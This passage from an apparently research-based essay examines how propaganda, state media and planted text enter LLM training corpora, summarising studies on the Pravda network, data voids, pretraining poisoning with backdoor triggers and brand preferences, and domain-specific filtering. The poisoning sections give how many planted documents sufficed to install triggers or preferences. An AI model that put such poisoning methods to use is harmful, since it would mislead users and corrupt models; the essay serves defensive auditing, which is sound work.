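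This is good causal evidence for Llama 2, and the researchers repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, because text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the scripted articles came last, with nothing else mixed in. CulturaX, by contrast, has about 60 other Chinese documents for every match.

Two further studies compared answers to the same question in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants judged pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated to hide the language of the question. They found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China, compared with 53% for questions about other subjects. Questions from ChatGPT users produced a similar pattern.

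These comparisons show that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't show that state media is the reason. Ordinary Chinese writers may also describe their country more favourably than foreigners do. Censorship could have the same effect by removing criticism from the corpus, without adding any propaganda.

The final study, which is purely correlational, covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language. Models generally described countries with less press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English, and the pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It didn't appear in questions about the United States or China, so these languages don't simply produce more positive answers about everything. But countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth,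 history and how much text they put online, and any of these differences could contribute.

Waight and colleagues think the Chinese government has so far influenced models unintentionally. It wrote for its own citizens, just as most web spammers wrote for search engines.

### Why controlled outlets now dominate state media

The largest count of state media in training data covers many more governments. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted every page in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb2, that came from the websites of a list of state media outlets. This gave 118 million articles in 114 languages. They used the 2025 ratings from the State Media Monitor project to class each outlet as independent, like the BBC, or controlled, like Russia's RT.

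In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. The page counts in the table, however, do not show a large increase in propaganda. They are approximate, calculated from the published percentages, and cover the first and last crawls in the study.

| English state media pages in one crawl | May 2013 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outlets | 470,000 | 21,000 |
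| Controlled outlets | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| All state media, as a share of the crawl | 0.36% | 0.19% |

Controlled outlets had only slightly more pages in 2025 than in 2013, while independent outlets had lost about 95% of theirs. If the independent outlets had kept their 470,000 pages, the controlled share would have been just over 40%.

The share changed in two main steps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages stayed about the same. Most of the increase came between two successive crawls, so a change in what Common Crawl collected seems a more likely cause than a burst of publishing. The second step began in 2024, when the number of independent pages fell sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers refusing crawlers. The earlier estimates of inclusion probability suggested that such refusals would raise corruption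 rates.

The result also depends on how broadcasters are rated. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled, and Li and colleagues applied that rating to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

### Small languages

State media makes up a tiny part of the English text, but a much larger part of the text in some other languages.

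| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | From state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Chinese and Russian have far more state media pages than Uyghur, but those pages make up a smaller share of the text in their languages. In a small language, a single broadcaster can supply a noticeable share of a model's training data in that language. Whether that is a problem depends on the broadcaster. The state media pages in Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) and Scottish Gaelic, for example, all come from independent outlets.

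Controlled outlets supply at least 10% of the Uyghur text, and the share could be higher because nearly all the other pages come from unrated outlets. The pages from controlled outlets may not all support the Chinese government, since Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, has also published in Uyghur.

The figure for Chinese is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Their figures could therefore greatly understate how much state-written text a corpus contains.

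### State media is not the same as falsehood

Li and colleagues do not judge whether the articles are true, and their categories would be a poor guide to their truth. The United States is the largest source of English pages from controlled outlets, with about 9.2 million, followed by Russia with 8.3 million. Qatar's Al Jazeera and the state news agencies of many small countries also count as controlled. Much of what these outlets publish is ordinary news about sport, weather and trade.

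When controlled outlets do mislead, they may not need false statements. Russian state media reported the official result of the 2014 referendum in Crimea, a 96.77% vote to join Russia, and wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" the country. Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia had annexed Crimea and that the vote took place under pressure from the Russian military. Like the savings review, the Russian coverage misleads mainly by omission.

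The sample also contained roughly 216,000 English articles from Russian outlets and 4,100 from Ukrainian outlets, a ratio of about 53 to 1. The Russian outlets' wording would therefore be much more common in a corpus even if every article on both sides were accurate.

### The Pravda network

Some political text appears to be written for machines. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish stories from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. A French government agency has linked it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

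Hardly anyone reads the network's articles. One of its English websites had about 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Advertising or sales to so few people could not cover the cost of millions of articles, which is one reason researchers suspect that the articles are meant for search engines and AI systems. The intention is hard to prove, but John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

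The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, checked how much of this material Common Crawl had saved. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab's report, found 37 articles from the network in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 English ones a year later. The English website publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them. DFRLab also thinks Common Crawl's crawler came to rank the website more highly.

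Links from well-connected websites could have contributed to that. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in many language editions of Wikipedia, including 28 links in Bashkir and 25 in Tatar, two minority languages of Russia.

Even if all 40,000 pages were in the same monthly crawl, they would make up only one in 50,000 of its roughly two billion pages. The count is also from the archive, not a finished corpus. Removing duplicates should delete many of the stories that the network repeats across its websites, although translations would survive. DFRLab expects the material to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is plausible for subjects with little other coverage, but the audit didn't test it.

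DFRLab looked for traces of older propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab gave the model the opening of an article to see whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced almost all of an RT article from January 2023, which claimed that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times that year.

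Other operations did worse. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the text that the researchers tested. Meta may still have trained on those pages, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, runs websites that load their articles with scripts. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Press releases on the same websites didn't depend on scripts, and the model reproduced one about a Chinese state television documentary almost exactly.

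### Do chatbots repeat Pravda's claims?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network a third of the time. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their own test, chatbots seldom repeated the network's false claims.

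| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
| Answers collected | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda page | 12% | 8% |

The results of the two tests differ mainly in how often chatbots repeated the claims, and are quite close on how often the answers linked to the network.

NewsGuard tested every chatbot on 15 false claims, using three prompts for each claim. One asked a neutral question, one assumed the claim was true, and one deliberately tried to elicit misinformation. Because the last kind made up a third of the prompts, the headline figure could be much higher than the rate most users would experience. NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for each kind. But four of the ten chatbots gave a false answer even to a neutral question, saying that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy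 of Donald Trump.

Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard treated chatbots as endorsing claims they had flagged. This is partly fair. NewsGuard counted a claim repeated with a warning as misinformation, but it recorded clear rebuttals separately, and these made up 48% of the answers.

The second test has weaknesses too. Its 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, each entered many times, so one or two unusual prompts could have changed the result. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known claims that the press had already debunked, and five matched obscure stories found only on Pravda websites. All 34 answers that linked to the network came from the NewsGuard prompts or the obscure ones. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

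Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is usually a data void, meaning a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject finds only the propaganda. They argue that if the network had manipulated the models, its websites would also appear in answers about well-covered subjects.

But a data void and deliberate manipulation can easily occur together. Someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at any of them, and the results would look the same as those of a targeted campaign. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out a campaign aimed at voids, but they think it unlikely because the network republishes almost everything it finds.

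Newer results support the idea that missing sources matter. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned websites in about 70% of their answers. GDI chose these subjects for their lack of coverage, so the rate doesn't measure how often users encounter such subjects.

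All these tests concern chatbots that can search the web, so a link to a Pravda page shows only that the chatbot found the page in a search. Neither side of the dispute measured what the models had learned in training. Data voids probably matter in training data too, since a hundred misleading pages will make up most of the text on a subject that hardly anyone else covers.

### Predicting political corruption

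Press freedom is the most useful predictor for politics because Reporters Without Borders publishes a score for every country, which an auditor can look up before opening the corpus. Text from countries with low scores tends to favour the government, partly because the state publishes more and partly because critics publish less. *TildeOpen LLM* treats Russian-language text on certain topics with particular suspicion for the second reason, since Russian law suppresses other views.

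The score is less useful for languages spoken in many countries. English-speaking countries mostly have a free press, yet the Pravda network publishes in English. Russian speakers in Latvia live in a democracy but share a language with Russian state media. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) reports on 18,263 answers collected from AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources linked to hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These citations again come from web searches, but the gap between Russian and Latvian shows that a small language isn't necessarily the most exposed.

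A given amount of propaganda is diluted less in a language with less text. If 40,000 Pravda pages in a language survived filtering, they would make up 19% of FineWeb2's text in Uyghur but about 0.006% in Chinese. Language size predicts corruption best in combination with press freedom, which helps to distinguish between small languages such as Belarusian and Nynorsk.

The third predictor is which publishers want to be crawled. A government that wants influence has a reason to let crawlers in, and it can afford to publish without a paywall. Many newspapers need readers to pay, so they have a reason to keep crawlers out. Money therefore affects the quality of political training data by removing honest text rather than by rewarding deception. It can't be the only reason for refusing crawlers, because the independent outlets that disappeared from FineWeb are publicly funded or publicly managed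 broadcasters. An auditor can easily check this predictor by comparing the robots.txt files of the main outlets in each language.

The scorecard ranks politics fifth, which may be about right for English, where state media supplies one page in 500. That rank is probably much too low for languages such as Uyghur and Belarusian, and for Chinese documents about political leaders. An audit should therefore measure politics separately in each language, and search for the wording of known state articles as well as count pages from state websites.

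## How much corrupted text it takes to change a model

The 40,000 Pravda pages are a tiny part of Common Crawl's archive, but they could be most of a model's training text on a subject that hardly anyone else has written about. A domain's corruption rate doesn't show this, because it covers the whole domain while a user asks about one subject at a time. The domain with the highest rate may not be the one where corrupted text changes models' answers most. To predict which domain that is, we need to know how much corrupted text it takes to change a model's answers, and whether the amount or the proportion matters more.

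### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to plant a hidden response to a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training corpus, and in those documents gibberish followed the trigger.

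With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

A model can learn to respond to a trigger phrase from 250 web pages, but that doesn't mean 250 pages can make it believe any claim. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document trains the model to respond differently. Somebody who wants a model to recommend magnets for arthritis has to compete with every page saying that magnets don't work. Adding clean text to the corpus adds more of those pages, but nothing about the trigger.

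Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the response would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect. Their count includes only documents that reach the corpus, and the HalfLife estimates suggest that most planted text does not.

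### Changing a preference between brands

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with planted text making up 0.1% of the data. One of their four attacks used no trigger, only planted text that favoured one product over another or made a false comparison, such as that California is larger than Texas. The models still leaned towards the planted answers after two rounds of further training on clean conversations. The paper also reports an effect at 0.001%, but only for an attack in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish.

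For a single subject, 0.1% is a lot of text. In Dolma it would be three billion tokens, compared with 4.3 billion for Wikipedia and Wikibooks together.

Graf and colleagues also tested lower rates. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair, all favouring the same company. They planted 40 of these in the training data and kept 20 for testing. They then trained models from scratch and checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Finally, they used only clean data to give the models instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation.

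The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the preference for the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before instruction training | 0.1% planted, before instruction training | 0.1% planted, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
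| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, the preference moved by about 19 points at every model size, but instruction training removed most of the effect in the two largest models. Planted text without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which is closest to an ordinary web page, had almost no effect on those two models after instruction training.

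Larger models moved more in the first column of results, but they also trained on more planted text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.001% of the training data was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. We can separate rate from amount by comparing two models that trained on similar amounts of planted text. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 planted tokens and moved by 11.1 points. At 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 and moved by 9.5 points. The effects were similar even though the larger model's corpus contained 11 times as much other text.

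This looks more like the trigger result than one might expect for famous companies, probably because few web pages say outright whether Citroën or Renault is better on rough roads, so the planted answers had little direct competition. Alber and colleagues' experiment was about vaccines, a subject with far more competing text, and its result at 0.001% was only weakly significant.

### Does the effect fade in frontier models?

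The trend in the last column is uncertain, though if it continued, planted brand preferences would almost vanish from the largest commercial models. The test had only 60 questions across the three pairs, so a shift of one to three points means that one or two answers changed. In the two largest models, the effect after instruction training was slightly bigger at 0.01% than at 0.1%, which suggests that these small differences are mostly noise.

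Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models several times larger. They used a different corpus and different later training, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide.

Triggers may become more effective as models grow. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted an association between a trigger and a harmful action, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents. In the most effective version, the share of test requests that produced the action at least once in 32 attempts rose from 13% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 93% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Every model was trained on the same amount of planted text, so the increase came from model size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for brands. The results may differ because one study tested triggers and the other tested preferences, or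 because the training methods were different.

None of these experiments tested an ordinary belief in a model with more than seven billion parameters. The largest commercial models are far bigger and receive much more training after pretraining. For now, it seems reasonable to expect corrupted text to have small effects on these models when a subject has plenty of honest text, and to treat the effect on other subjects as an open question.

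### When true and false text compete

Two studies controlled how much of the text on a question was false. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) started with models that had already learned simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They continued training these models on a corpus entirely about 52 such facts, mixing true and false statements in different proportions. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions, where the false solutions all followed the same wrong rule.

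| Share of the text that was false | Churina and colleagues: models gave the false answer | Krestnikov: model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | Not tested |
| 50% | 27–33% | About half |
| 60% | Not tested | 72% |
| 80% | Not tested | 90% |
| 90–100% | Over 55% | Not tested |

The two columns measure different things, but both rise as the share of false text increases. The figures in the first column are lower partly because of what the models already knew, and partly because many answers matched neither the true nor the false version.

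Churina and colleagues also found that common facts shifted more than specialised ones when the models saw the same proportion of false statements. If this holds more widely, common facts are safer in practice because the corpus contains so much accurate text about them, not because models are inherently more resistant to false statements about them.

When the wrong solutions were random, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 59% of the probability, although correct and incorrect solutions were equally common. When the wrong solutions all followed one rule, the correct one had no clear advantage. Honest mistakes on the web are often scattered, while a seller or a government repeats the same claim. Deceptive text could therefore do more damage than an equal amount of honest error, though results from small models doing algebra may not apply to large ones describing a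 war.

Counting pages also gives every page equal weight. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when training texts conflict, models tend to favour formal writing with few spelling mistakes, and larger models do so more strongly. A fabricated research paper may therefore influence a model more than several forum posts that contradict it.

### Data voids

Data voids, which may explain chatbots' links to Pravda pages, also affect ordinary web searches. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term for web search. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. A search for it mostly returned pages that websites generate automatically for every town. Anyone could probably have reached the first page of results by writing a few new pages and doing some basic search optimisation.

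A void can also appear suddenly. In November 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town that few people had searched for. Within hours, manipulators on Twitter and Reddit had falsely linked the town and the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement, and the claim had reached the first page of search results.

Voids like this matter less for training, because honest reporters soon fill them with thousands of pages, which a corpus usually includes. In a later version of *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd describe two other kinds that could last much longer. Manipulators can invent a term that nobody else uses, such as a name for a supposed conspiracy. Honest writers can also abandon an outdated term that people still search for, leaving it open to anyone who wants to exploit it. The training data for a model built years later could still contain almost nothing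 else about either term.

Models may also depend more on web searches for obscure subjects. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models and finds that when the prompt contradicts a memorised answer, they are generally more likely to keep that answer if the subject was common in training. On an obscure subject, a model has less other information to counter a misleading page, whether the page is in its training data or its search results.

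### Relative share

Suppose all 40,000 Pravda pages were about one obscure subject, and honest writers had published 10,000 pages on it. The Pravda pages would make up 0.002% of a crawl of two billion pages, but 80% of the pages on that subject. If there were a million honest pages, the Pravda pages would make up less than 4%.

The Pravda network actually covers many subjects, but it could still supply most of the pages on a small one. If it published 100 pages about a minor incident that honest reporters covered in 25, its share would again be 80%.

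The better quantity to predict is therefore the relative share of corrupted text on each question:

*relative share = corrupted documents on the question ÷ (corrupted + honest documents on the question)*

Documents that reject a false claim count as honest text here, and documents that don't address the question are left out. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) uses a similar measure for text that models look up. The researchers added up to seven one-sided articles on each of 42 topics to a collection of 51,898 documents. All the articles on one side made up about 0.6% of the collection, so they instead calculated the articles' share of the argumentative documents on each topic.

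A domain's corruption rate can be a poor guide to the share of pages on a particular topic that are corrupted. A finance domain might have a million documents, of which 10,000, or 1%, are corrupted. Of the corrupted documents, 9,000 give misleading advice on mortgages, alongside 300,000 honest pages about mortgages. The other 1,000 praise a new cryptocurrency that only 50 honest pages mention. Corrupted pages then make up about 3% of the pages on mortgages and 95% of those on the cryptocurrency. Deleting the 9,000 mortgage pages would cut the domain's corruption rate by about 90% but would not make the model any more accurate about the cryptocurrency.

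Relative share also explains why triggers are so easy to plant. The planted documents are the only text about the trigger, so their share stays at 100% however large the corpus becomes. But a high share isn't enough. Planting 100 documents about a trigger failed, even though their share was also 100%. A model has to see a claim often enough to learn it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports that models recall facts more reliably the more often those facts appear in the corpus. An auditor should therefore record the number of corrupted documents as well as their share.

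Adding honest text doesn't always help, at least against hidden traits. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes small models fine-tuned on examples that used old bird names to plant a persona. The models showed the persona more often when the clean examples used modern names for the same birds, perhaps because the contrast made the pattern clearer. They almost never showed it when the clean examples were general instruction data. The models were fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, so the result may have little bearing on false beliefs learned in pretraining.

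The hardest part of measuring relative share is deciding which documents address the same question. Few pages may discuss a particular new cryptocurrency, but thousands warn against any investment that promises guaranteed returns. A model that applied those warnings would be harder to mislead than one would expect from the 95% share. An auditor could calculate the share once for the named product and once for the type of product, then treat the two results as a range.

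Jia and colleagues came close to measuring relative share in health by counting documents that support or reject 12 disputed claims. An audit of deception would also need to separate deceptive supporting documents from sincere ones, but a model learns from both, so the combined figure may better predict its answers.

### Which domains rise and fall

Ranking subjects by the share of their text that is corrupted moves some up and others down within the same domain. In health, famous false claims fall and obscure supplements rise. Narrow research subjects also rise, such as a particular gene on which a paper mill may have written several of the few papers. In finance, mortgages and large banks fall, while new cryptocurrencies, unknown brokers and the stocks of tiny companies rise. "Best account" rankings may also rise if most of their writers earn commissions.

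Political topics move up the ranking most in small languages, where there is the least other text to dilute propaganda, and on censored subjects, where honest pages are missing. Well-covered disputes in English move down.

Pornography drops furthest, because most of its spam contains few claims that anyone would ask a model about. Much gambling spam is also repeated phrases, and there is plenty of honest text about how odds work. But affiliates may have written nearly all the reviews a model could use to judge whether a particular online casino is trustworthy.

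The ranking should also account for how often people ask each question. As *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out, users see this kind of disinformation only if they ask something very specific about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. A moderate share of corrupted text about a common medicine could mislead more people than a 95% share about an obscure cryptocurrency.

Even the control domains contain questions on which there is little honest text. Botany as a whole should have a low corruption rate, but botanists may have published only a few dozen pages about a rare moss. Someone selling an extract of the moss could outnumber those pages with a few hundred machine-written ones that invent medicinal uses for it.

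## Filtering a corpus domain by domain

Corpus builders could filter high-risk subjects more strictly than others. However, their current filters mostly screen for junk, pornography and bad writing, and catch deception only when it appears alongside one of these.

### What common filters look at

A website blocklist is a list of addresses to leave out. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports using one called UT1 for OSCAR, a multilingual corpus. Schools use the same list to control what pupils can open. People and programs add websites to it. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries and another section covers gambling, so UT1 addresses the top two domains on the scorecard. But no blocklist can include a website that nobody has reported yet, and blocking a hacked school website would also remove the school's honest pages. In *Olmo 3*, the address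 filter also looked for banned words inside addresses, but it removed only 0.9% of the documents.

Word lists filter the text itself. The builders of C4 dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that the list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive phrases. A false article about diabetes need not contain any of these words, so the filter can miss it. The Olmo team deleted lines containing stock phrases such as "items in cart". This makes the text cleaner, but it can remove the only sign that an article about a supplement came from a shop.

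Rules about length, symbols and repetition account for most of the documents that filtering removes. In Olmo 3, length rules removed 40% of the starting documents, symbol rules 22% and repetition rules 12.5%. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-generated text, lists similar rules from Dolma, which discards pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words.

Builders often choose these limits by comparing good and bad samples. Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl. Pages on which fewer than 12% of lines ended in punctuation were much more common in the worse version, so they chose 12% as a tentative cut-off. Such a rule catches lists of keywords but misses deceptive text written in sentences. It also rejects some honest pages, because menus and captions have no full stops. *DeGenTWeb* stopped using a similar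 Dolma rule to discard whole pages because it rejected many valid texts.

Classifiers come closest to judging content. FineWeb-Edu's filter is a small model trained to reproduce a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM's selects text that resembles a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. Other corpus builders use Wikipedia as their example of good text. Wettig and colleagues applied the first two filters to their corpus, keeping about 15% of the text each time. Pages in the "Spam / Ads" format fell from 2.2% of the text to 0.5% with the educational filter and 1.4% with DCLM's, so the educational filter kept about 3% of the spam and DCLM's kept about 10%. But that format mostly covers crude spam, the easiest kind to recognise.

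### Why a well-written false article passes

Suppose the supplement seller publishes a 900-word article under the invented doctor's name, recommending a herbal capsule in place of insulin. The website is new, so no blocklist includes it. The article contains no offensive words, is a normal length, and uses full sentences without much repetition.

DCLM's classifier wouldn't stop it either, because it uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. An accurate article might contain "cannot replace insulin" where the false one has "can replace insulin". If the rest of the text is the same, nearly all the words and pairs match, so the two articles get almost the same score. The larger model in the FineWeb-Edu filter could detect the difference, but it was trained to score educational value, so an article that explains blood sugar clearly before selling the capsule could do well. Graf and colleagues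 note that quality filters weren't designed to detect planted text.

Builders can also train a classifier to detect harmful pages. Mendu and colleagues trained one, HarmFormer, on labels from GPT-4o. On a test set with the same kind of labels, it found 88% of the pages with harmful sexual content, and 92% of its flags were correct. For ideological harm, which includes health disinformation, it found 57% of the pages, and 64% of its flags were correct. A larger share of its flags would be wrong in a real corpus, where harmful pages are rarer.

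### When most removals are mistakes

Even a good deception filter would need different settings in different domains. Suppose a filter catches 80% of corrupted pages and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The table shows the result of running it on 10,000 pages from each of two domains.

| | 10% of pages corrupted | 0.5% of pages corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pages removed | 800 of 1,000 | 40 of 50 |
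| Good pages removed | 450 of 9,000 | 498 of 9,950 |
| Removals that are correct | 64% | 7% |
| Corruption rate afterwards | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The builder loses roughly one good page for every two corrupted pages removed in the first domain, and about 12 good pages for every corrupted page removed in the second, where the corruption rate was low before filtering.

The builder can use the domain's corruption rate to set the threshold. Suppose that keeping a corrupted page does four times as much harm as losing a good one. The builder should then delete a page if the chance that it is corrupted is above 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds for each page:

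*odds that the page is corrupted = odds for its domain × strength of the evidence*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the page's filter score is among corrupted pages than among good ones. In a domain where 10% of pages are corrupted, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so a strength of 2.25 is enough to justify deleting a page. Where 0.5% are corrupted, the starting odds are 1 to 199, and the strength has to be about 50. A mildly suspicious score could be enough in the first domain, but in the second the builder should require much stronger evidence, such as text that matches a known spam network.

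This suggests strict filtering in domains with high incentive scores and very light filtering in domains such as astronomy. But incentive scores are rough, and a wrong guess can make the filter remove mostly clean pages. If a builder assumes that 10% of finance pages are corrupted when the real figure is 2%, only a quarter of the filter's removals will be correct. It would be safer to use the incentive scores to decide which domains to audit first, then set each domain's filtering threshold from its measured corruption rate.

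Some subjects need their own starting odds. If several hundred pages about a rare moss suddenly appear, for example, the builder shouldn't use the odds for botany as a whole.

### How WebOrganizer and Dolma 3 set thresholds

Some builders already vary their thresholds by subject, though for other reasons. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts pages by topic and format. They used small models to decide how much text to take from each combination of topic and format, then took the pages with the highest quality scores in each until they had enough. A page would have to rank much higher within its combination if they wanted a tenth of that combination's text than if they wanted half.

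They tested this on models with just over a billion parameters. A model averaged 54.2% on nine tests with the educational filter and a single threshold, and 56.2% with separate thresholds. Builders can therefore treat subjects differently without making the model less capable, at least on these tests.

A single threshold removes a larger share of some subjects than of others. DCLM's filter raised politics from 7.9% of the text to 12.4%, and games, which include gambling, from 3.0% to 4.7%. The educational filter cut games to 0.6%.

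The Olmo team used WebOrganizer's topics, but not its formats, to build Dolma 3. The team dropped the bottom 40% of each topic by quality. It included more copies of the higher-quality text that remained, and how steeply the number of copies rose with quality depended on how much text the team wanted from the topic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model whose developers adopted the same approach with 20 quality tiers, so the approach seems to be spreading.

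The Olmo team chose these settings for Dolma 3 to improve test scores, not to address corruption, and dropped the same share of every topic whether or not anyone had a reason to lie about it. Such filtering could increase the share of fluent deceptive text. Suppose that this text makes up 1% of a topic, that all of it is in the top 5% by quality score, and that the topic contributes as much text after filtering as before. If the team includes every page in that top 5% seven times, the deceptive share rises to 7%. Filtering would remove the same text if it scored in the bottom 40%.

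Topic thresholds also depend on sorting pages into the right topics. The Olmo team used a simpler and faster topic classifier than the original. In a test against language models' labels, it found 82% of health pages and 75% of finance pages, but only 57.5% of adult pages. The other adult pages would have been assigned to different topics and filtered by those topics' thresholds.

Filtering by format as well as topic would allow much finer targeting, since WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats give 576 combinations. A corpus builder could filter strictly where deception is likely to be profitable, such as ranked lists in finance and product pages in health, and leave academic articles about banking alone. This approach would miss articles from paper mills, which would be classified as academic writing.

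### How TildeOpen filtered Russian text

In March 2026, the Latvian company Tilde described TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Its developers filtered the training data by topic specifically to remove Russian state propaganda. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, they knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this.

The developers began with blocklists of websites known for disinformation, in all languages. The lists included the Pravda network and Russian outlets banned in the European Union. The developers describe excluding the banned outlets as a legal obligation rather than a research decision.

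The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, so the developers sorted it into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They looked at each cluster's keywords and deleted the clusters about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents and left about 77.5 billion tokens, more than for most of the other languages.

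The developers cite Russian law as their reason for treating Russian differently. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and other laws restrict speech about LGBT people. Most Russian web text comes from inside Russia, so on these subjects it mainly reflects the view the state permits. The developers argue that writers in the model's other languages can disagree in public.

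This is a good reason to distrust the text, even without proof that any particular page is false. Their case is weaker where they cite NewsGuard's disputed test of chatbots, which didn't measure what the models had learned in training.

Nobody knows whether the filtering worked. The developers couldn't afford to train a second model without it, and they ran no tests of political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of the languages. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. They also accept that it may have lost some knowledge of Russian society, such as what forums contain.

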